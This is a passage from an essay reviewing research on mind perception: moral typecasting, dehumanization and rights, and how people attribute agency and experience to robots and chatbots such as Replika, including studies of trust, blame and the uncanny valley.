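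Typecasting may seem to contradict the 2007 survey, whose analysis placed agency and experience at right angles, as if one had no bearing on the other. Gray and Wegner answer that agency and experience can be separable without being independent, and that the axes can be rotated by 45 degrees. One axis then runs from no mind to a full mind, and the other from mostly experience to mostly agency. Typecasting concerns where people place someone on the second axis, whatever the total amount of mind. This makes the two findings compatible, though it doesn't predict typecasting.

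Later tests support some parts of moral typecasting better than others. According to FORRT's *Moral typecasting*, the large replication project Many Labs 2 (2018) confirmed that people hold an adult who harms a baby more responsible than a baby who harms an adult, with an effect of 0.95 standard deviations compared with 0.80 in the original study. Most people would have predicted this without knowing the theory, however. Typecasting also implies that a moral role brings agency with it, so people should see more agency in villains than in neutral people. But in the six studies of *Perceiving the agency of harmful agents*, participants saw less agency in people and companies that did harm than in neutral or benevolent ones, even after the researchers allowed for how likeable each seemed. This result is closer to what research on dehumanization would predict.

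### Rights, responsibility and their loss

The main consequence for the perceived entity is moral standing. Waytz and colleagues follow the 2007 survey in linking experience to moral rights and agency to moral responsibility. Gray, Young and Waytz find the same link in public arguments. Opponents of abortion and animal experiments stress what a fetus or an animal can feel, while people who want to try adolescents as adults stress the adolescents' self-control and ability to plan.

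Seeing too much mind in an entity can hurt it by making it a target for blame. Waytz and colleagues give the example of parents who think their infant misbehaves on purpose and abuse it in retribution. The study they cite examined how people at risk of abusing children respond to the pain and intentions of an adult victim, so it supports the example only indirectly. They think seeing too little mind is the more serious problem in everyday life, because someone who appears to lack a mind loses moral standing and may be treated like an animal or an object.

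The review describes two forms of this dehumanization. People who seem to lack experience and warmth are seen as robotic, cold and cruel, which encourages others to attack them when given the chance. People who seem to lack agency, competence and civility are seen as subservient or like animals, which others use to justify confining them and depriving them of human rights.

This does not fit neatly with the idea that rights come from experience, since here people lose rights because they seem to lack agency. The word "rights" probably covers both protection from pain, which depends on seeming able to feel it, and freedom to run one's own life, which depends on seeming able to plan and decide. Someone who locks up a patient "for his own good" may be quite sure that the patient can suffer. The distinction would also explain how a corporation, which people credit with plans but hardly any feelings,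 can have a right to speak.

Later research has narrowed the claim about attacks. Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017) found that people who saw less mind in victims were more willing to accept harm to them for practical gain, as in sweatshop labour, but no more willing to support harm they considered deserved, as in capital punishment. A punisher wants the offender to understand the punishment and suffer, which requires a mind. Dehumanization may therefore explain why people are indifferent to victims' suffering better than it explains why they seek revenge.

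### Do people eat cows because they see no mind in them?

Waytz and colleagues leave open whether people eat cows because they fail to see minds in them, or fail to see minds in them because they eat them. A correlation can't show which. Vegetarians see more mind in farm animals than meat-eaters do, but this could be why they gave up meat or a result of giving it up. The same ambiguity applies to a study of prison staff, cited by Gray, Young and Waytz, in which executioners dehumanized inmates more than guards and support staff did.

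Experiments show that behaviour can change how much mind people see. Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010) gave participants either dried beef or nuts, then asked them about a cow. Gray, Young and Waytz report that those who had eaten beef saw less mind in the cow. Loughnan and colleagues were more cautious, reporting that eating beef directly reduced the moral status participants gave the cow, but only indirectly reduced the capacity to suffer they saw in it. Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues (2012) found clearer evidence. Meat-eaters saw less mind in an animal on its way to slaughter than in one on its way to another field, and they denied animals' minds more when they expected to eat meat soon. Similarly, people who were reminded that their own group had killed members of another saw less humanity in the victims.

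Harm can also lead people to see more mind in a victim. Ward, Olsen and Wegner (2013) found that people saw more mind in a patient in a vegetative state, a corpse or a robot when they read that someone had deliberately harmed the victim than when there was no such harm. The two-role template predicts this, because a culprit implies a victim who can suffer.

Whether harm lowers or raises perceived mind may depend on who is to blame. Someone about to eat a steak has a reason to think that cows feel little, but someone reading about a cruel nurse has no harm of their own to excuse. Research on blaming victims has found a similar difference. In a 1976 study, participants blamed a victim only if they were themselves responsible for the suffering. In a later study of torture, people who had played no part in it blamed victims less when the victims suffered more.

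There is also causal evidence for the other direction, that how people think about minds affects their moral judgements. In a study that Gray, Young and Waytz describe, researchers used magnetic pulses to disrupt a brain region that people use when thinking about other minds. Participants then gave less weight to what a wrongdoer had intended and more to what had happened. The study concerns the contents of a mind and not whether there is one, but it shows that moral judgement changes when thinking about minds is impaired. The link in the review's question therefore runs both ways. Its strength in each direction is harder to judge, because the experiments use different victims and measures.

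### Is mind perception the essence of morality?

Two years after the review, Gray and Waytz, with Liane Young, made the much stronger claim that all moral judgement rests on the two-role template. On this view, an act seems wrong when people perceive an intentional agent causing a patient to suffer, even if the suffering isn't real.

Gray, Young and Waytz support the claim partly with evidence that people who have trouble seeing minds also make unusual moral judgements. In one survey, people with more autistic traits saw less agency in adults, and in another study adults with Asperger's syndrome assigned unusually high blame for accidents. People with more psychopathic traits saw less experience in adults, children and animals. They also cite Gray and Ward (2011), who asked about 100 people to name a morally wrong act. Of these, 51% named a direct harm such as murder or rape. This suggests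 that harm is the typical case of wrongdoing, but it doesn't show that every wrong is a kind of harm.

The main objection is that people condemn acts that have no victim. Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues argue that morality has several separate domains, including loyalty, respect for authority and purity, which covers taboos about sex, food and the body. In a well-known example, people still condemn sex between adult siblings who use contraception and enjoy it, even after they run out of reasons. Gray, Young and Waytz reply that people can sense harm even when they know there is none, just as a visitor on the glass walkway over the Grand Canyon can know it is safe and still be afraid of falling. They add that people who judged offences from all of Haidt's domains reported victims even for the supposedly victimless ones.

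The walkway comparison is good, but it makes the theory hard to test. If people who say nobody was hurt may still perceive harm without realizing it, almost no answer could count against the theory. Tests that don't rely on people's reports of harm are therefore more useful, and one of these concerns intent. If every moral judgement uses the same template, the agent's intention should matter as much for incest as for poisoning. Young herself had found, with Rebecca Saxe, that it matters less for incest. Sweetman and Newman, in *Replicating different roles of intent across moral domains*, call this difference arguably some of the strongest experimental evidence for separate moral systems. Gray, Young and Waytz reply that disgust evolved to protect the body, so it serves as a quick warning of possible suffering. That may explain where disgust comes from, but it doesn't show that a disgusted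 person sees a suffering victim.

A study by Kupfer and colleagues did not find this difference, but *Reexamining different roles of intent across moral domains* (2026) reanalysed their data with a model that treats ratings as ordered categories instead of evenly spaced numbers, and the difference became significant. The difference could mean that purity and harm belong to separate moral systems, but it fits equally well with a single system that gives intent less weight when the offence concerns purity.

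## Does the framework explain how people treat robots and chatbots?

Waytz and colleagues wrote little about machines in 2010. They noted that lonely people attribute mental states to machines and that people sometimes hold computers morally responsible. They also devoted a box to the uncanny valley, the unease or revulsion that people feel at a robot that looks almost human. Plainly mechanical robots seldom have this effect, and a robot that fully passed as human presumably wouldn't either. They gave three possible explanations. Odd features may violate evolved standards of beauty, humanlike robots may remind people of death, or these robots may seem to have agency without experience, and so a mind that is "disturbingly incomplete".

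### Unease at machines that feel

The third explanation came from unpublished work by Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner, who had almost reversed their conclusion about machines by the time they published it. In *Feeling robots and human zombies* (2012), they argued that machines unnerve people when they seem able to feel, not when they seem unable to.

Jang, Lee and Song (2026), in *Uncanny Valley in Conversation*, describe two of Gray and Wegner's experiments. In one, people found a robot more unnerving when they could see its humanlike face than when they could see only its mechanical parts. Perceived experience, but not perceived agency, accounted for the difference. In the other, a computer that could supposedly feel hunger and fear unnerved people more than one that could only plan and act, although neither looked human. A further experiment found that people were also unnerved by a person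 who seemed unable to feel. Gray and Wegner propose that people see feeling as essential to humans and foreign to machines, so a mismatch in either direction disturbs them. The 2010 paper's idea of an "incomplete mind" therefore still explains why unfeeling humans are disturbing, but robots disturb people by seeming to have more of a mind than a machine should.

Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues (2020) found the same order in online experiments with written descriptions: robots described as able to feel seemed eerier than robots described as able to plan, which seemed eerier than robots described only as tools. But Jang and colleagues also cite an analysis of many studies in which a robot's appearance often mattered more than its described feelings. Once people could see the robot, a written description of its feelings made almost no difference.

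Oudah, Makovi and colleagues (2024) raise a different problem in *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust*. They used six images ranging from mechanical to human. People saw the most experience in the most human image, which was also the furthest from the uncanny valley. Gray and Wegner could reply that a robot that looks entirely human no longer seems like a machine, so its apparent feelings don't clash with anything. At the uncanny image, perceived experience rose while perceived agency dipped slightly, and Oudah and colleagues suggest that agency may also play a part. That suggestion depends on one image in a single sequence, which they chose from five sequences because it had a deep valley.

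Researchers can test the idea through what a chatbot says. Jang and colleagues had 193 Korean students go through a scripted session with an AI counsellor called Cure, which appeared either as a faceless device or as a photograph of a woman. Cure presented painful experiences as plain facts, as something another person had told it, or as its own. With the faceless device, ratings of intimacy rose from 3.25 out of seven for plain facts to 4.21 for another person's experiences, then fell when Cure claimed the pain as its own. With the photograph, ratings generally rose from facts to another person's experiences to Cure's own.

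A clash between feelings and machinery would produce this pattern, but the evidence is limited because the peak comes from a single condition. The researchers excluded 21 of that condition's 52 participants because an unusual number of responses had arrived within a short period and looked different from the rest. They measured closeness and trust rather than eeriness.

### How much mind people see in AI now

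People still see AI as having some agency and very little experience, much as visitors to the Mind Survey saw the robot Kismet in 2007. All ratings below use seven-point scales.

| Study | People | Entity | Thinking and acting | Feeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, November 2024 | 470 | Large language models | 4.60 (cognitive) | 1.75 (emotional), 1.12 (bodily) |
| *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, before a chat | 46 | AI in general | 4.24 (agency) | 2.31 (experience) |
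| The same study, after a chat | 46 or fewer | A Replika companion | 3.92 (agency) | 2.29 (experience) |

For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked people more directly, in May 2024, how likely it was that some AI system already had subjective experience. The median answer was 5% among 825 US adults and 1% among 582 AI researchers. The averages were higher, at 16% and 12%, because a minority in each group gave much larger figures.

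People don't necessarily see more of a mind in more capable systems. When Chen and colleagues repeated their survey with new participants in August 2025, ratings of five cognitive capacities fell from 5.58 to 5.22, while ratings of five "emotional" capacities hardly changed (2.14 and 2.19). Both surveys predate the models of 2026.

Those five "emotional" capacities were free will, thoughts, intentions, beliefs and self-awareness, so labeled because participants rated them much as they rated feelings. The five cognitive capacities were reasoning, computing, knowing, remembering and intelligence. In the 2007 model, thought, memory, planning and self-control all belong to agency. People readily credit language models with competence but not will, and a single agency score does not show this difference. This is probably the most serious problem that chatbots pose for the two-dimensional model,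 because whether people blame a machine may depend more on its apparent intentions than on its intelligence.

### What makes a chatbot seem to have a mind?

The review traces mind perception partly to the perceiver's need for company. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) tested this idea in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They randomly assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle. They analysed the 155 people who finished, 78 of them in the chatbot group.

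Loneliness on the first day had almost no correlation with how much people later anthropomorphized the chatbot (ρ = 0.03, on a scale from −1 to 1). The desire to connect, which the researchers measured with items such as "I want or need company right now", was clearly correlated with it (ρ = 0.40). The word-game players also attributed some mental states to their games, but how much they did so had almost no correlation with their desire to connect (ρ = 0.07).

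With 78 people, the margin of error is about 0.2 either way, so the trial can't rule out a weak link with loneliness. Still, wanting company seems to matter more than lacking it, which fits the earlier result for attachment anxiety. Both results are correlations, since the researchers randomized the daily task and not the desire for company, and people who want company may differ from others in other ways. The trial also didn't test the review's other motive, the wish to understand and predict.

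The review's examples of how a perceived entity can resemble a human were its looks and speed. A chatbot may have no face or body and resemble a human only in its language. Coherent, responsive or emotional text gives the impression of a mind behind it, even to people who know they are talking to a computer. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) call this "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds.

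Language is a kind of likeness to humans, so the framework can cover it. But Kismet could only babble, while a chatbot can tell people that it has feelings. Jang and colleagues tested the effect of such talk by having 41 adults read all three versions of Cure's messages. The experience they attributed to Cure rose from 3.24 for plain facts to 3.78 for second-hand stories and 4.34 for messages about its own pain.

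What people hear about chatbots also affects how much mind they attribute to them. Chen and colleagues randomly assigned their 470 participants to watch a short video that presented language models as machines, as tools or as companions, or to watch no video. The companion video raised ratings of cognitive capacities (5.00, against 4.47 in the other groups) and emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62), but not bodily ones. The effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video mentioned, and they found it again nine months later with 604 new participants.

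This is good causal evidence, but it doesn't fit neatly into either set of causes in the review. All the participants judged the same technology, and random assignment should have balanced their motives across groups. They differed in what a third party had told them. The older three-factor theory could treat this as a change in the knowledge that people bring to an entity. The review's grid has no obvious place for what a third party says about an entity, such as when a company advertises its chatbot as a friend.

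### Does seeing a mind satisfy the need for company?

Waytz and colleagues left this question open, and the 21-day trial partly answers it. The more people anthropomorphized Replika, the more they reported that it had affected their social interactions and relationships (ρ = 0.52), and they mostly described the effects as good. Guingrich and Graziano propose that the desire to connect leads people to see a mind in the chatbot, which makes the chatbot matter more to their social lives. Their statistical model is consistent with this, but it can't establish the order of events.

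The word-game group is a reason for caution, because its members also reported larger social effects if they anthropomorphized their games more (ρ = 0.33). With fewer than 80 people in each group, the difference between 0.33 and 0.52 could easily be due to chance. A word game is unlikely to improve someone's family life by seeming to have a mind, so the correlation may exist because some people give high ratings to whatever a questionnaire asks about.

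Less direct measures showed no benefit. The two groups did not differ in loneliness or on a social health scale covering friendships, support and belonging. Within the chatbot group, anthropomorphism did not correlate significantly with social health either. Replika users wanted company more than the word-game players did after one week (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale) and after two weeks, though the difference had gone by the last day. They should have wanted it less if Replika had satisfied their need for connection. Four weeks after the trial, 22% of the chatbot users who answered a follow-up survey said they had continued with Replika, while 62% of the players had continued with the games.

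So three weeks of chatting with Replika did not satisfy the need for company in people assigned to do it. People who seek out a companion chatbot might respond differently. The trial also didn't vary how much of a mind people saw in Replika, so it can't fully answer the question.

The October 2026 experiment in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* was designed to vary how much of a mind people saw in a chatbot. Before a 15-minute chat with a Replika character called Jackie, 46 people read a description that either credited Jackie with a "deep mind and emotion" or denied that it had any. Those who read the first description were somewhat more inclined to see Jackie as someone they could feel in step with, but no more inclined to expect inspiration or personal growth from it. However, the description hardly changed how much of a mind they saw in Jackie, so the result is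 hard to attribute to mind perception.

Participants' earlier beliefs were more informative, though these are only correlations. People who already thought AI could feel saw more potential for closeness, while people who thought it could plan and think saw more potential for growth. Loneliness again made almost no difference.

### Kindness, trust and blame

The 2007 survey linked experience to protection from harm and agency to responsibility. Oudah and colleagues extended this work to decisions about money. In a dictator game, which measures altruism, a player decides how much of a sum to give to a partner who has no say. In a trust game, the amount given triples and the partner decides how much to return.

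First, 730 people played a dictator game and a trust game with robots represented by the six images. People gave more in the dictator game when they saw more experience in an image, and more in the trust game when they saw more agency. Perceived experience explained 91% of the variance in gifts, and perceived agency explained 65% of the variance in trust. These figures compare averages for only six images, which may also have differed in attractiveness, and they don't show how well perceived mind predicts what one person will do.

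A second experiment, with 150 people, tested cause and effect by keeping the robot's image the same and varying whether it was described as able to feel pain and whether it was described as able to plan and control itself. People gave more to robots described as able to feel, whether or not they could plan, and trusted robots described as able to plan, whether or not they could feel. This is the clearest evidence from machines that the two dimensions affect treatment differently, although telling people that a robot feels pain also strongly hints at how to treat it.

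*The Mind in the Machine* (2014), by Waytz, Heafner and Epley, used a driving simulator to study trust in self-driving cars. People whose car had a name, a gender and a voice trusted it more than others trusted the same technology without these features. Their heart rates were also calmer during a simulated accident, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Self-Driving Cars More Human May Gain Drivers’ Trust*.

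Humanizing a machine doesn't always make people trust it more. In Chen and colleagues' first study, people who had watched the companion video trusted language models' output less (4.31 out of seven) than people who had watched the tool video (4.77). In the second, participants accepted a language model's answers to factual questions 74% to 77% of the time, whichever video they had seen. A voice may make a car seem better at driving, but a friendly personality doesn't improve a chatbot's knowledge of facts.

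Blame fits the framework less well. If agency brings responsibility, drivers of the humanized car should have blamed it more for the accident, but they blamed it less. Guingrich and Graziano cite a similar 2019 result, in which people who saw a more sophisticated mind in an automated vehicle blamed it less for hitting a pedestrian.

Kawai, Miyake and colleagues (2023), in *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, suggest a reason. When it is unclear who caused a failure, people may doubt that an intelligent machine did. In their study, 48 people played a game for money with a human, a robot and a computer, and the researchers arranged for the winnings to be disappointing. Players who saw more agency in the robot considered it less of a cause of the result, while those who saw more experience in it held it more responsible. Neither link appeared for the computer.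 The study is small and correlational, but it shows how agency could make a machine seem a more suitable target for blame but less likely to have caused the failure.

Yochanan Bigman, Waytz, Ron Alterovitz and Gray had already proposed a more detailed account in *Holding Robots Responsible* (2019). They expected people to blame a robot if it seemed to understand its situation, act intentionally and have free will. People now deny that language models have intentions or free will, among other capacities. They could therefore rate a chatbot high on agency overall and still not blame it.

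The four experiments in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* tested moral concern but not responsibility. In all, 2,702 Americans read about Corion, an imaginary AI assistant that was described as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Autonomy meant that Corion set its own goals and acted independently, and sentience meant that it could sense things and had feelings. Participants then rated Corion's mind and said how people should treat AI in general.

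Sentience and autonomy both increased moral concern. The researchers conclude that sentience increased it more, but the difference was small and inconsistent. On a scale about respecting and not damaging AI, autonomy had the larger effect when they tested each capacity separately (0.44 standard deviations against 0.24). Sentience had the larger effect in the third experiment, and the two were about equal in the fourth and largest. In that last experiment, either capacity alone raised concern, and having both added little. Autonomy also made AI seem more harmful in every experiment that varied it, while sentience did so in only one of three.

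The two capacities were also hard to separate. In the second experiment, which described Corion only as sentient or not sentient, sentience raised its perceived autonomy by 37 points out of 100. In the first, autonomy raised its perceived sentience by 30 points. People seem to assume that a machine that feels also has a will of its own and, to a lesser extent, the reverse.

That assumption may explain a result from Dreksler and colleagues, who asked how people should treat an AI system that definitely had subjective experience. On the 2007 pattern, experience should bring rights first. Instead, strong majorities of the public and of AI researchers said such a system should be accountable for its actions. Both groups gave the least support to autonomy, civil and political rights, and rights to computing resources. Support for protecting the system's welfare was far below support for protecting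 animals and closer to support for protecting businesses. Respondents may have pictured a powerful agent that can also feel, rather than a patient in need of protection. A majority of the public thought such systems would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without experience.

Seeing a mind in a machine may also affect people who are neither the perceiver nor the perceived. In a 2023 experiment by Kim and McGill, described by Guingrich and Graziano, participants who had watched a robot dance were afterwards more willing to condone inhumane treatment of service workers than those who had watched it move objects. The review's four cells do not cover effects on such third parties.
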